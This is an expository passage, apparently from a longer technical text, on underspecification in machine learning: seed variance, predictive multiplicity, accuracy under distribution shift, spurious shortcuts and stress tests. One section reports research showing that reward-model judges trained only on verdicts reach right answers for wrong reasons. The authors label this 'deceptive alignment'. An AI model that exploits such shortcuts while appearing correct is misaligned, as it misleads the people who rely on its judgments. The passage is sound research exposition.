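The evidence is weaker for skin conditions. Ten classifiers that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds varied more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall, notably on types II and IV of a six-point scale from pale to dark. To test whether small groups explained this, D'Amour and colleagues randomly reassigned the skin-type labels among the images, which kept each group's size but removed any connection to skin type. The shuffled groups varied at least as much as the real ones in 29% of shuffles for type II, 54% for type III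 and 42% for type V, so sampling noise easily explains those three results. The figure was low only for type IV, at 3%, with 798 images. Even that is modest evidence, because four independent tests of pure noise would produce at least one figure of 3% or lower about one time in nine. The researchers call the result exploratory.

The next ensemble used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The researchers trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit, the component that carries information from one time step to the next. The models' normalised PRAUC, a measure of how well they catch injuries without raising false alarms, ranged from 34.59 to 36.61.

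Hospitals diagnose kidney injury from the level of creatinine in the blood. Most patients have it measured in the morning with a routine set of tests, but staff who are worried about a patient may take extra samples at other hours and run fewer tests on them. A predictor can therefore pick up the staff's suspicions from when samples are taken and which tests are run, as a skin classifier can from surgical ink. The timing may not mean the same thing at a hospital that does its rounds at different hours.

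For the stress test, D'Amour and colleagues shifted each patient's records by a fixed number of hours. In a second version, they also removed the blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between models, especially in the second version. Two models that differed only in their seeds responded very differently, and their changed decisions were mostly for different patients or times. Some change in the decisions is legitimate, since kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests carried some medical information, but that doesn't explain why one model's decisions changed so much more than the other's. The training data didn't force the models to rely on the time of day either, because a version trained without timestamps scored just as well on the i.i.d. test.

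The last medical example is a polygenic risk score rather than a neural network. It adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case pressure inside the eye. Many variants are so closely correlated that it is hard to tell from the data which of them matters, so a pipeline groups them into clusters and keeps one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores by varying which variant they kept, and trained them on mostly British participants in UK Biobank, a large British health database. All 1,000 did about equally well on other British participants but varied much more on participants classed as non-British. Performance in the two groups was only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.135 (interval 0.07 to 0.20). The variants chosen by a popular software tool predicted slightly better for British participants but had no advantage for the others.

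### How much of the variation is noise?

Any test with a finite number of examples will give equally good predictors slightly different scores. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, argues that for ordinary tests this accounts for nearly all the variation in scores between networks trained with different random seeds. The evidence includes 60,000 networks trained to convergence on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. Jordan then split the test photographs into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their lead was almost entirely luck.

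The analysis treats each test photograph as a coin with its own bias. Suppose a share eᵢ of the networks get photograph i wrong. If a network's mistakes on different photographs are unrelated, the variance of the scores on n photographs will be

noise variance = (1/n²) × Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

Real differences between networks add to this, because they make mistakes come in groups. For example, a network that handles drawings badly will get many drawings wrong at once. The variance of the networks' true accuracies is therefore approximately what remains after subtracting the noise:

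true variance = n/(n − 1) × (observed variance − noise variance)

On CIFAR-10 the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and noise alone would have produced 0.145. The remaining variance corresponds to a true standard deviation of about 0.033 points. For two-class problems, Jordan also shows that if the networks are well calibrated as a group, the noise variance is about e/2n, where e is the average error rate and n is the number of examples. With 10% errors on 10,000 examples, accuracy should vary across seeds with a standard deviation of roughly 0.22 points even if all the networks are equally good.

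Jordan also found that the objection doesn't extend to shifted data. In a second experiment, 1,000 smaller ResNets trained on ImageNet had a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on the ordinary test, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a collection of sketches. The differences on shifted data are real even though the networks are practically equal on P, which supports the main claim of D'Amour and colleagues, but they are small. Among 50 such networks, we would expect some pair to differ by more than a point on the sketches, but most pairs would be much closer.

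D'Amour and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a permutation test, which estimated how often the networks would differ as much as they did if the errors were distributed among them at random. For the ResNet-50 networks, this would happen 20% of the time on the ordinary test and 0.2% of the time on ObjectNet. For the pixelated photographs, a rough calculation is enough to rule out chance. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 photographs, so at an accuracy of 19.7%, unrelated mistakes can produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, but the observed figure was 2.4. Chance doesn't explain BERT's results on swapped subjects and objects either. Even if HANS had contained only 100 such sentences, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 4 points, compared with the 17 that McCoy and colleagues observed.

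*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes further evidence from the weights of those BERT models. Juneja and colleagues examined whether one model's weights can be changed gradually into another's without passing through much worse models. Sorting the 100 models this way gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their accuracy on the lexical-overlap sentences. The models that used grammar and the models that relied on shared words were in separate regions of good solutions, which is hard to explain as random error in a test.

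Jordan's result affects how to read the low rank correlations. If the differences between MNLI scores are mostly luck, they can't predict anything, including accuracy on HANS. The correlation of 0.07 is therefore poor evidence that skill at ordinary inference and skill at grammar are unrelated. It does show that, in practice, nobody could have used the MNLI scores to choose the best of these models for HANS.

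Sometimes the seed does change a model's quality on P itself. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger BERT 1,000 times on a small dataset of paraphrases, the true standard deviation across runs was 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller BERT. Developers can use the i.i.d. test to identify the better runs in this case, so they gain something by retraining and keeping the best one.

Fixing the seed lets other people reproduce a training run, but it doesn't make the outcome less arbitrary. Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of a long training run and changed nothing else. The resulting network disagreed with the unaltered one on 5.14% of the test photographs, while two networks trained from different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. An equally reasonable run would therefore have given different answers for about one photograph in twenty.

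### Different answers for the same case

Someone who only wants to know how many photographs a network will label correctly has little reason to care which ones it gets wrong, but which cases a model gets wrong matters a great deal to a patient or defendant whose result depends on the random seed used in training. Research on Rashomon sets treats this dependence on the seed as a problem of predictive multiplicity.

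Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree. They can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, so if each has an error rate e, they disagree on at most 2e of the inputs. With more models, the share of inputs on which at least two of them differ can grow past that limit. Apicella and colleagues call this share the ambiguity of the set. Among the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues, pairs disagreed on an average of 6.9% of the MNLI examples, but on 28% of the examples some models were right and others wrong. All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all were wrong on 526.

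Measuring ambiguity may not require a huge number of models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) compared small sets of models with a set of about two million. It found that the small sets could closely approximate the large set's ambiguity, provided their models varied in all the ways that matter, including their training data. An auditor who changes only the random seed could therefore miss much of the disagreement.

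*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes three ways to reduce predictive multiplicity. The first is to correct outliers, which are examples whose recorded label none of the good models can predict. The second is to use validation data to find and fix models that are biased near a given case. The third is to take pairs of models that disagree near a given case and adjust their predictions until they are less biased. Developers can then train a single interpretable model to reproduce the reconciled predictions.

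This would make decisions less dependent on luck, but consistency is a different property from credibility. McCoy and colleagues' models were highly consistent on passives, and almost all of them were wrong. Models that agree can also reach the same answer on different grounds, which is called decision-basis multiplicity. Apicella and colleagues look for it by comparing the features that an explanation method marks as important for each model, but they warn that a mismatch doesn't prove that the models' internal workings differ. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) likewise treats conflicting predictions as only one kind of multiplicity, and adds that they are not always harmful.

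### Newer language models

BERT is small and old by current standards. Research from 2025 and 2026 finds that the seed still matters in newer language models, although the detailed evidence comes from small ones.

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned language models with different seeds on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks. Both overall scores and individual predictions varied significantly. Because the scores varied, some of these runs may not have had the same score. The changes in individual predictions are closer to predictive multiplicity than the changes in scores are.

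Repeated pre-training has shown more stability. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) worked with Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They trained nine new versions of each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers), making 50 runs with the originals. Apart from a few outlier runs, performance on later tasks, the linguistic information inside the models and the phases of training were generally very similar whatever the seed. This stability is compatible with the earlier findings, because BERT's MNLI scores were stable too.

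Size may also make models more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models trained with different seeds differed in the probabilities they gave to the next token (a word or part of a word). Early in training the models quickly became more similar, then diverged sharply. Later, all but the smaller models slowly converged again, and larger models did so faster. The models agreed more on frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than on rare tokens and content words, so an average over ordinary text could show close agreement even if the models still differed on unusual material.

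*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) is the most direct successor to the 2020 experiments. Yang and Park pre-trained a small language model 278 times on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified the cities only by code numbers, so the model had to infer their positions. All the runs finished pre-training with a loss within a 5% band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each resulting model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The stress test mixed the two groups.

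Accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Runs with lower pre-training loss tended to do better (a correlation of −0.41), but only two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best. The variation persisted when Yang and Park compared runs with even more closely matched losses. On an i.i.d. test after fine-tuning, which used new examples of the kind each run had trained on, the median run scored 89%, and runs that never generalised did as well as runs that did.

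Yang and Park also tested what caused the difference. When they trained two poor runs to copy the internal representations of one of the best runs, accuracy on the mixed examples rose to 28% and 27%. When they trained the poor runs to copy the good run's outputs instead, the poor runs' answers on ordinary text moved closer to the good run's, but accuracy on the mixed examples stayed at 7%. A poor run and a good run could therefore agree on most ordinary text even though the poor run lacked internal representations it would need later.

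These results come from a tiny model in an artificial world, and most of the 278 runs failed the stress test, so the size of the effect won't carry over directly to other systems. But Yang and Park reproduced the copying result in Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. In the smaller model, copying a strong run's representations raised accuracy from 26% to 40% on questions that require two linked facts.

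The question remains open for much larger models, partly because training several copies is expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds of a large model, and its own comparison used three. The trend that Fehlauer and colleagues found suggests that large models with different seeds will agree more on ordinary text, but this may not hold for stress tests. Copies of BiT disagreed on 6% of ordinary photographs, compared with 16% for copies of the smaller ResNet-50, but the BiT copies varied more when the contrast changed.

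## Do accuracy and credibility rise together?

Networks that differ only in their random seed are a special case. Someone choosing a model usually compares different designs with clearly different scores, and the i.i.d. test is a better guide there. On many datasets, models that score higher on the i.i.d. test also score higher on a shifted one. How much this helps depends on the kind of shift and the gap between the scores.

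### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence for relying on accuracy comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from large neural networks to nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training example. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out examples from its training distribution and on examples from a different distribution, then plotted the two accuracies as a single point.

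Both axes of the plots use a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The points often fell very close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
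| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a remake of the same test | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, photographs from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a remake of the same test | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
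| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

Models usually lost accuracy under the shift, but by a predictable amount. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without fine-tuning lay on a different line, with a smaller drop between the two tests, so part of the usual drop seems to come from training on CIFAR-10 itself.

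Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. In Camelyon17, models judge from images whether a patch of breast-cancer tissue contains a tumour, and the shifted test comes from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on the new one. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced this variation but did not eliminate it. The pattern also failed to hold for some kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 pictures, notably random noise added independently to every pixel, for which R² was only 0.44.

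### Why a line can hold

To explain the lines, Miller and colleagues analysed a simple case with two classes, each a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also pushes them in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P)

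where Φ⁻¹ is the probit conversion. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy on P falls to about 92%, and one with 84% falls to about 76%. The random push hardly matters, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to whatever direction a given classifier relies on. The approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows.

The line disappears if someone who knows the models chooses the shift to harm them. D'Amour and colleagues chose the shift this way in their analysis of random features, which is why equally accurate predictors performed differently under it. The line can also disappear if the clouds are stretched in some directions but the shift adds equal noise in every direction. Miller and colleagues tested this part of the theory by giving the added noise the same correlations between pixels as the CIFAR-10 pictures have, and R² rose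 from 0.44 to 0.93.

Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra proposed another explanation. A near-linear trend follows if each kind of example is about as common after the shift as before, and if a weaker model is rarely right on an example that a stronger model gets wrong. Both conditions are plausible for a remade test set, but the second is much less so when one model relies on shape and another on the background.

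### When the shift reverses a shortcut

Consider again the photographs in which shape is right 95% of the time and the background 97%, and a predictor that sides with shape in a random fraction q of conflicts. Its accuracy on P is

0.97 − 0.02q

Once the background is uninformative, the predictor's accuracy is 0.50 + 0.45q, as before. Increasing q lowers accuracy on P and raises accuracy after the shift, so these predictors also lie exactly on a line, but this one slopes downwards. Each additional point of accuracy on P corresponds to a loss of 22.5 points after the shift.

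Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found falling lines of this kind in real data, as they report in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks trained on the Camelyon17 tissue images with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, stopping after between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, more passes slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. They then trained more last layers with a penalty that pushed them to use different features, which gave a wider range of accuracies. Across this wider range, accuracy on the new hospital rose with accuracy on the familiar ones, then fell. They also found inverse relations of varying strength on four of five other datasets, without the penalty.

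Earlier studies could easily have missed this pattern. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the models trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one chart, the falling pattern vanished, leaving a vertical streak of models with similar i.i.d. accuracy but very different accuracy on the new hospital. A study that keeps only the models with the best i.i.d. score will produce the same picture. Teney and colleagues say they cannot estimate how common inverse relations are, and on Camelyon17 the i.i.d. differences within ordinary training were small. Still, their result shows that we cannot assume out-of-distribution accuracy will rise with i.i.d. accuracy on a new task.

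ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours partly predict their labels, is a standard laboratory version of a reversed shortcut. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) used three versions, with colour and label correlated at +90%, +80% and −90%. Baseline methods were accurate on the first two but did poorly on the third, where colour predicted the wrong label. Adding a training set with a correlation of −80% brought the worst result much closer to the typical one. A few more training sets of the right kind can therefore improve the worst result in a way that a larger sample from P cannot.

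*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) uses an existing distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift. In a diversity shift, the new inputs come from a region that the training data did not cover, but the process that generates the data stays the same. In a correlation shift, a spurious correlation in the training data changes or reverses. Fog on a photograph is close to a diversity shift, and the −90% digits are a correlation shift. Good performance on one doesn't imply good performance on the other.

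### Do the usual tests contain the harmful shifts?

The many rising lines have two possible explanations. Harmful reversals may be rare in practice, so that accuracy is usually a safe guide. Or researchers may have mostly tested models on shifts where the shortcuts still work.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue for the second. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature, and show that a strong positive line should not appear when those conditions hold. They also audit leading shifted datasets and find that most still show the line. If they are right, those datasets can't be used to test whether removing shortcuts is worthwhile, because the shortcuts never hurt accuracy enough. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic,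 that change the correlations from outside.

This is a good objection to using such datasets to test for shortcuts, but the lines can still be informative for other purposes. A company that expects its satellite images to change only as they did between 2013 and 2016 has reason to prefer the more accurate model, even if the images wouldn't suit a study of spurious correlations.

A rise in overall accuracy can also hide a fall on some groups of examples. In an invented example, a new model is 4 points better than the old one on 70% of the shifted examples and 5 points worse on the other 30%, so it gains 1.3 points overall. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an algorithm, OODSelect, to look for such groups in widely used datasets. It found subsets, some of them more than half of the shifted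 test, in which models with higher i.i.d. accuracy did worse. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that chest X-ray models with better overall diagnostic performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disorders of the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity.

Because the algorithm searches for examples that don't follow the line, we can't infer from the size of these subsets how often a random group of patients would be worse off. With enough models and images, a search can also find an inverse pattern by chance. The X-ray result is more persuasive than a bare list of images because it concerns recognisable medical conditions, which a hospital could check separately before adopting a model.

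### Noisy labels and irrelevant details

Like a reversed shortcut, wrong training labels can turn the line downwards. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained until they fit every label, including the wrong ones.

If a correctly drawn 3 is labeled as an 8, the network can fit that label only by using details peculiar to the image. Sanyal and colleagues call these details nuisance features because they are irrelevant to the task. Each has a small effect on the output, and on ordinary test images the effects largely cancel, but a shift in the data can push many of them in the same direction. If a prediction has a margin of 5 units and each nuisance feature moves it 0.1 units the wrong way, 20 features leave the answer unchanged, but 100 reverse it. Sanyal and colleagues prove a more general version for linear classifiers. They show that the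 chance of an error grows with the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, under conditions that include small margins and a shift that works against the classifier's weights.

In experiments on a coloured version of handwritten digits, i.i.d. and shifted accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong and moved in opposite directions when many were. The researchers also fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images whose content was correlated with the region. The line relating the two accuracies sloped downwards when label noise had a probability of 0.5 and the networks fitted every training label. It sloped upwards when the labels were clean and, less clearly, when the labels were noisy but the networks had not fitted every example, for instance because training stopped early.

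In a simulated linear problem with noisy labels, larger training sets raised i.i.d. accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy, because the same rate of noise produces more wrong labels to memorise. The satellite experiment used a noise probability of 0.5, far higher than in most curated datasets, so it shows that shifted accuracy can fall as i.i.d. accuracy rises, but not that it usually does. A spurious correlation alone may not be enough to reverse the positive relationship between the two accuracies, since the relationship did not reverse when the same satellite images had clean labels.

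### Large gaps and small gaps

A nearly perfect line across many models is compatible with wide differences among models that tie. Suppose that a group's i.i.d. accuracies are spread evenly from 60% to 90%, and that shifted accuracy rises point for point with i.i.d. accuracy, apart from random scatter. (For simplicity this uses ordinary percentages rather than the probit scale.) The i.i.d. accuracies have a variance of 30²/12, or 75. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 1 point, then

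R² = 75 / (75 + 1²) = 0.99

If two models from the group differ by g points in i.i.d. accuracy, their expected difference after the shift is also g. Each model has its own scatter of 1 point, so the standard deviation of the difference is 1 × √2, or 1.4 points. If the scatter is normal, the chance that the higher-scoring model is still ahead is Φ(g/1.4). The table also gives the result for a scatter of 2.4 points, the spread that D'Amour and colleagues found among retrained ImageNet networks on pixelated photographs. R² is still 0.93 with that larger scatter.

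| Gap on the i.i.d. test | Still ahead, scatter of 1 point | Still ahead, scatter of 2.4 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 points | 53% | 51% |
| 1 point | 76% | 62% |
| 2 points | 92% | 72% |
| 5 points | over 99.9% | 93% |

The i.i.d. test is an excellent guide when the gap is 5 points, if the linear relationship holds, but barely better than a coin toss when the gap is 0.1 points. R² depends on how much the accuracies of the models in the study vary. If the i.i.d. accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, as within a set of retrained networks, the same scatter of 1 point would give an R² of 0.01.

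Miller and colleagues therefore don't contradict D'Amour and colleagues. A user can rely on accuracy to decide to replace a poor model with a much better one, but not to choose among near-optimal models. That is often the choice left once developers have made the obvious improvements.

### One shifted test covers one contract

Even where accuracy on shifted data rises in line with accuracy on the original data, a user may also need the system to detect inputs that belong to none of the classes it was trained on. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models on this task. Up to the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 (76.19%), more accurate models tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. From that level upwards the correlation was −0.08, so further gains in accuracy brought no benefit and perhaps a slight loss. Many of the less accurate models had gone through adversarial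 training, a defence against inputs altered to cause errors, so the positive correlation may reflect that training as much as accuracy.

*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar result for methods of learning from wrong labels. When half the labels in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, were randomly corrupted, several methods had nearly the same accuracy but differed widely in how well their networks recognised unfamiliar inputs.

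Success on one test under distribution shift may not carry over to another. Strong models tend to do well on all such tests, so a plain correlation between results on two tests would mostly reflect general quality. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore removes the part of each result that i.i.d. performance predicts and tests whether the remainders are correlated. This matters to someone choosing between models with equal i.i.d. scores.

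### Changing the reasons while the score stays put

Developers have reason to pursue credibility separately from accuracy, because they can sometimes change what a model relies on without changing its accuracy score. One example is a kidney-injury model that D'Amour and colleagues retrained without timestamps, though the result is preliminary and the choice of blood tests may still reveal when staff were worried.

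Deleting an input is impossible when the unwanted feature is part of the picture. Developers can instead add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × dependence on the unwanted feature

The number λ sets how much accuracy they are prepared to give up.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports the benefit of removing a spurious signal on ColoredMNIST. With 500 training examples, accuracy after the shift was 69.0% for ordinary training, 74.5% for a method aimed at removing colour, and 82.0% for a reference model using grey images. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90.0%, 91.5% and 93.0%. Most of the improvement came from more data, unlike in the simulation with memorised label noise. According to the paper, removal should be easiest when the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly between training sets, as colour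 does, and harder when the shift is subtle.

Penalising a network for relying on irrelevant details also requires knowing which details are irrelevant. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), which trains networks using visual explanations of their outputs, includes experiments on pictures of dogs with labelled backgrounds. Few hospitals have comparable labels for every irrelevant detail in their scans.

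### Training several different models

The penalty in *Predicting is not Understanding*, with which Teney and colleagues made their models differ, does not require anyone to name the shortcut in advance. A model's input gradient records how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For two models with gradients g₁ and g₂, the penalty is

cos²(g₁, g₂)

which is 1 if they are sensitive to the same changes and 0 if the gradients are perpendicular. The idea of independent models comes from earlier work by Ross and colleagues. On its own, the penalty tends to produce models that each rely on a few isolated pixels, so Teney and colleagues added a second one. It discourages sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural images.

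The test images were collages of four small pictures, showing a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, each of the four predicted the label perfectly. Each shifted test kept one picture informative and randomised the others. Ordinary training produced a network that ignored every picture except the handwritten digit, so it scored 99.8% when the digit was informative and about 50%, or chance, in the other three tests. The new method trained eight models, then combined the features of some of them. The best resulting model for each test averaged 85.4% across the four, against 85.5% for networks trained directly on the shifted data.

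However, a model that used only the vehicles in the collages could not have matched the i.i.d. score of one that used the digits, because even a network trained specifically on the vehicles was right only 68.6% of the time.

The Camelyon17 tissue images are a more realistic test. Teney and colleagues retrained only the final classifier on top of a fixed network. Accuracy on the new hospital was 68.4% with ordinary training and 82.5% for the best model of each run. These figures assume perfect selection, because the researchers used the new hospital's answers to find the best model. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals did not help identify that model, and the best model for one unfamiliar set of hospitals was typically not the best for another. However, accuracy on 1% of the new hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, would have been enough to choose a model, since it correlated almost perfectly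 with accuracy on the rest.

Training different models therefore creates better candidates, but somebody still has to choose one using evidence from outside P.

### Rewarding a judge for its reasons

Developers have begun to apply the same thinking to language models. A reward model predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use its predictions to train other models. If the reward model predicts correctly by relying on shortcuts, a model trained with it may learn to exploit those shortcuts.

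Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured whether such judges give the reasons that people give. They split each human explanation into points and used another language model to count how many appeared among the judge's reasons. In one case, people compared two sets of advertisements that had to stay under 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini picked the right winner but matched none of the four human points. It praised the emoji and the winning answer's statement that it was under the limit. The larger o3 picked the same winner after checking the length and noticing that the loser never named the product, and it matched three points. Across the test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50% lower.

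Wang and colleagues then trained judges with two rewards. One depended only on the verdict. The other multiplied a score for the verdict by a score for the reasons, so a right verdict for the wrong reasons received little reward. During training, verdict scores were nearly identical under both. On the main test, the share of human reasons that the judge recovered fell from 25% to 21% with the verdict-only reward and rose from 25% to 37% with the combined one. The share of the verdict-only judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

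Some of the improvement from 25% to 37% is unsurprising, since the second judge was trained on the quantity being measured. On creative writing, which had different annotators, its score rose only from 24% to 25%, while the verdict-only judge's fell to 17%. Results on outside benchmarks are better evidence that the reasons mattered. The larger of the two judges trained with the combined reward scored 87.1% on one difficult benchmark and 82.0% on another. Its verdict-only counterpart, which had looked equally good in training, scored 84.9% and 75.7%.

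Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge's verdicts then did not follow from them. The method also needs human explanations, which are expensive to collect. It measures how well the judge's written reasons agree with human ones, so a judge could decide on some other basis and still give the right reasons. Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but their results don't require any intention to deceive.

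### Why averaging may not help

People often combine the predictions of several equally accurate models to improve accuracy, and this also seems a natural way to avoid choosing among them. It works when the models make unrelated mistakes. If three models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time.

When most models share a shortcut, their mistakes are related, and averaging their predictions can be less accurate than picking one model at random. In the earlier set of tied models, 30% follow shape and 70% follow the background. Once the background is uninformative, a model picked at random scores 63.5% on average (0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50%). A majority vote scores 50%, because it follows the background in every conflict and overrides the minority that correctly rely on shape.

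*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of spurious correlation. Averaging helps with the weak kind, where an image feature is loosely associated with several wrong classes and misleads different networks in different ways. In the other kind, a feature is tied to exactly one wrong class, such as a sea background that suggests a ship. Plain averaging failed completely in the collage experiment of Teney and colleagues, but on questions about photographs, an average of their deliberately varied models did slightly better than ordinary training. Averaging is more promising when the models already rely on different features and most of them rely on good ones.

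### When the trade-off is real

A trade-off remains under structural failure, where the shortcut carries information that the intended features lack. Teney and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear model, adding a spurious feature can lower the error on P and raise it after the shift. Training until the i.i.d. score stops rising can then make a model worse for its users.

Such a trade-off holds only for a particular set of models and methods. On Camelyon17, other researchers have used additional knowledge of the task to beat the best results of Teney and colleagues, both on the familiar hospitals and on the new one. An apparent conflict between accuracy and credibility can therefore arise because the pipeline lacks information that researchers could supply.

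If the conflict persists, the right choice depends on how often the shortcut will fail in use. Take the photographs in which following the background scores 97% on P and following shape scores 95%. Let r be the share of future photographs in which the background is uninformative. The background-follower's accuracy in use is

0.97(1 − r) + 0.50r = 0.97 − 0.47r

while the shape-follower's remains 0.95. The two are equal when r is about 4%. Above that, the predictor with the lower test score gives more correct answers in practice, and if mistakes on the unusual photographs are especially costly, it is the better choice at an even smaller share.

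## What can tests on altered inputs show?

To learn which cue a predictor relies on, evaluators have to observe it on inputs where the cues point to different predictions. The training distribution P may contain few such inputs or none, so evaluators have to pick them out, collect them or make them. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that do this, called stratified, shifted and contrastive evaluations. Each can falsify a different kind of contract. Passing a test is evidence in a predictor's favour only if one that relied on the wrong cues would probably have failed.

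### Splitting the results by subgroup

A stratified evaluation uses the ordinary test set. The evaluator groups the test examples by a feature, such as skin type, and calculates the predictor's accuracy in each group. The requirement is that the predictor perform about equally well in all the groups, and a gap too large to be due to chance shows that it does not.

Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, shows why this is useful. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain into the chest, and the tube is visible on later X-rays. A predictor can score well by recognising the drain, but then it won't help with patients who haven't been diagnosed yet. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports experiments on two large X-ray collections, CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, in which performance fell when the researchers left out the images with drains. The predictor's reliance on drains would explain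 the fall, but patients without drains may also have smaller collapses that are harder to see. Comparing results with and without those images can't separate the two explanations.

Stratified evaluation also requires that someone has recorded the feature and that the groups are large enough. In the skin-condition study by D'Amour and colleagues, only 109 test images showed skin of type V. A predictor with 70% accuracy would have a margin of error of about 9 points on so few images. Because every example comes from P, stratified evaluation also can't reveal anything about inputs that P never produces.

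### Moving to a shifted dataset

A shifted evaluation measures average performance on a new distribution, P′. The evaluator can create P′ by applying the same transformation to every test input, such as pixelating photographs, and keeping the labels, or by collecting new data differently, for example with another camera or at another hospital. The contract is that average performance stays above a stated level under that particular change.

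If performance falls below that level, the predictor has broken the contract, whatever the cause. The cause is harder to find, because a new hospital may have different machines, patients and record-keeping habits. Accuracy can also stay the same when an alteration changes a fifth of the answers. In a set of 1,000 images, for example, it could turn 100 right answers into wrong ones and 100 wrong answers into right ones. An evaluation on shifted data will also miss any shortcut that works as well there as on the original data.

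### Changing one thing at a time

A contrastive evaluation uses matched sets, each containing an original input and one or more copies altered in a specified way. The evaluator runs the predictor on every member of a set and compares the outputs. If the change is irrelevant to the task, the contract is that the output stays the same. Jiang and Zhai tested a contract of this kind with reworded puzzles. If the change is relevant, the contract is that the output changes accordingly.

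Because the rest of the input stays fixed, a change in the output must come from the alteration, provided the predictor always gives the same output for the same input. Language models often don't, so evaluators have to run each version several times.

A contrastive evaluation covers only the alterations somebody made, and a model's output can be stable under all of them and still be wrong. A skin classifier that answers "benign" for every photograph will pass any test in which the output should stay the same. To detect this failure, the evaluator also needs pairs in which the output should change.

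### How much a correct answer counts

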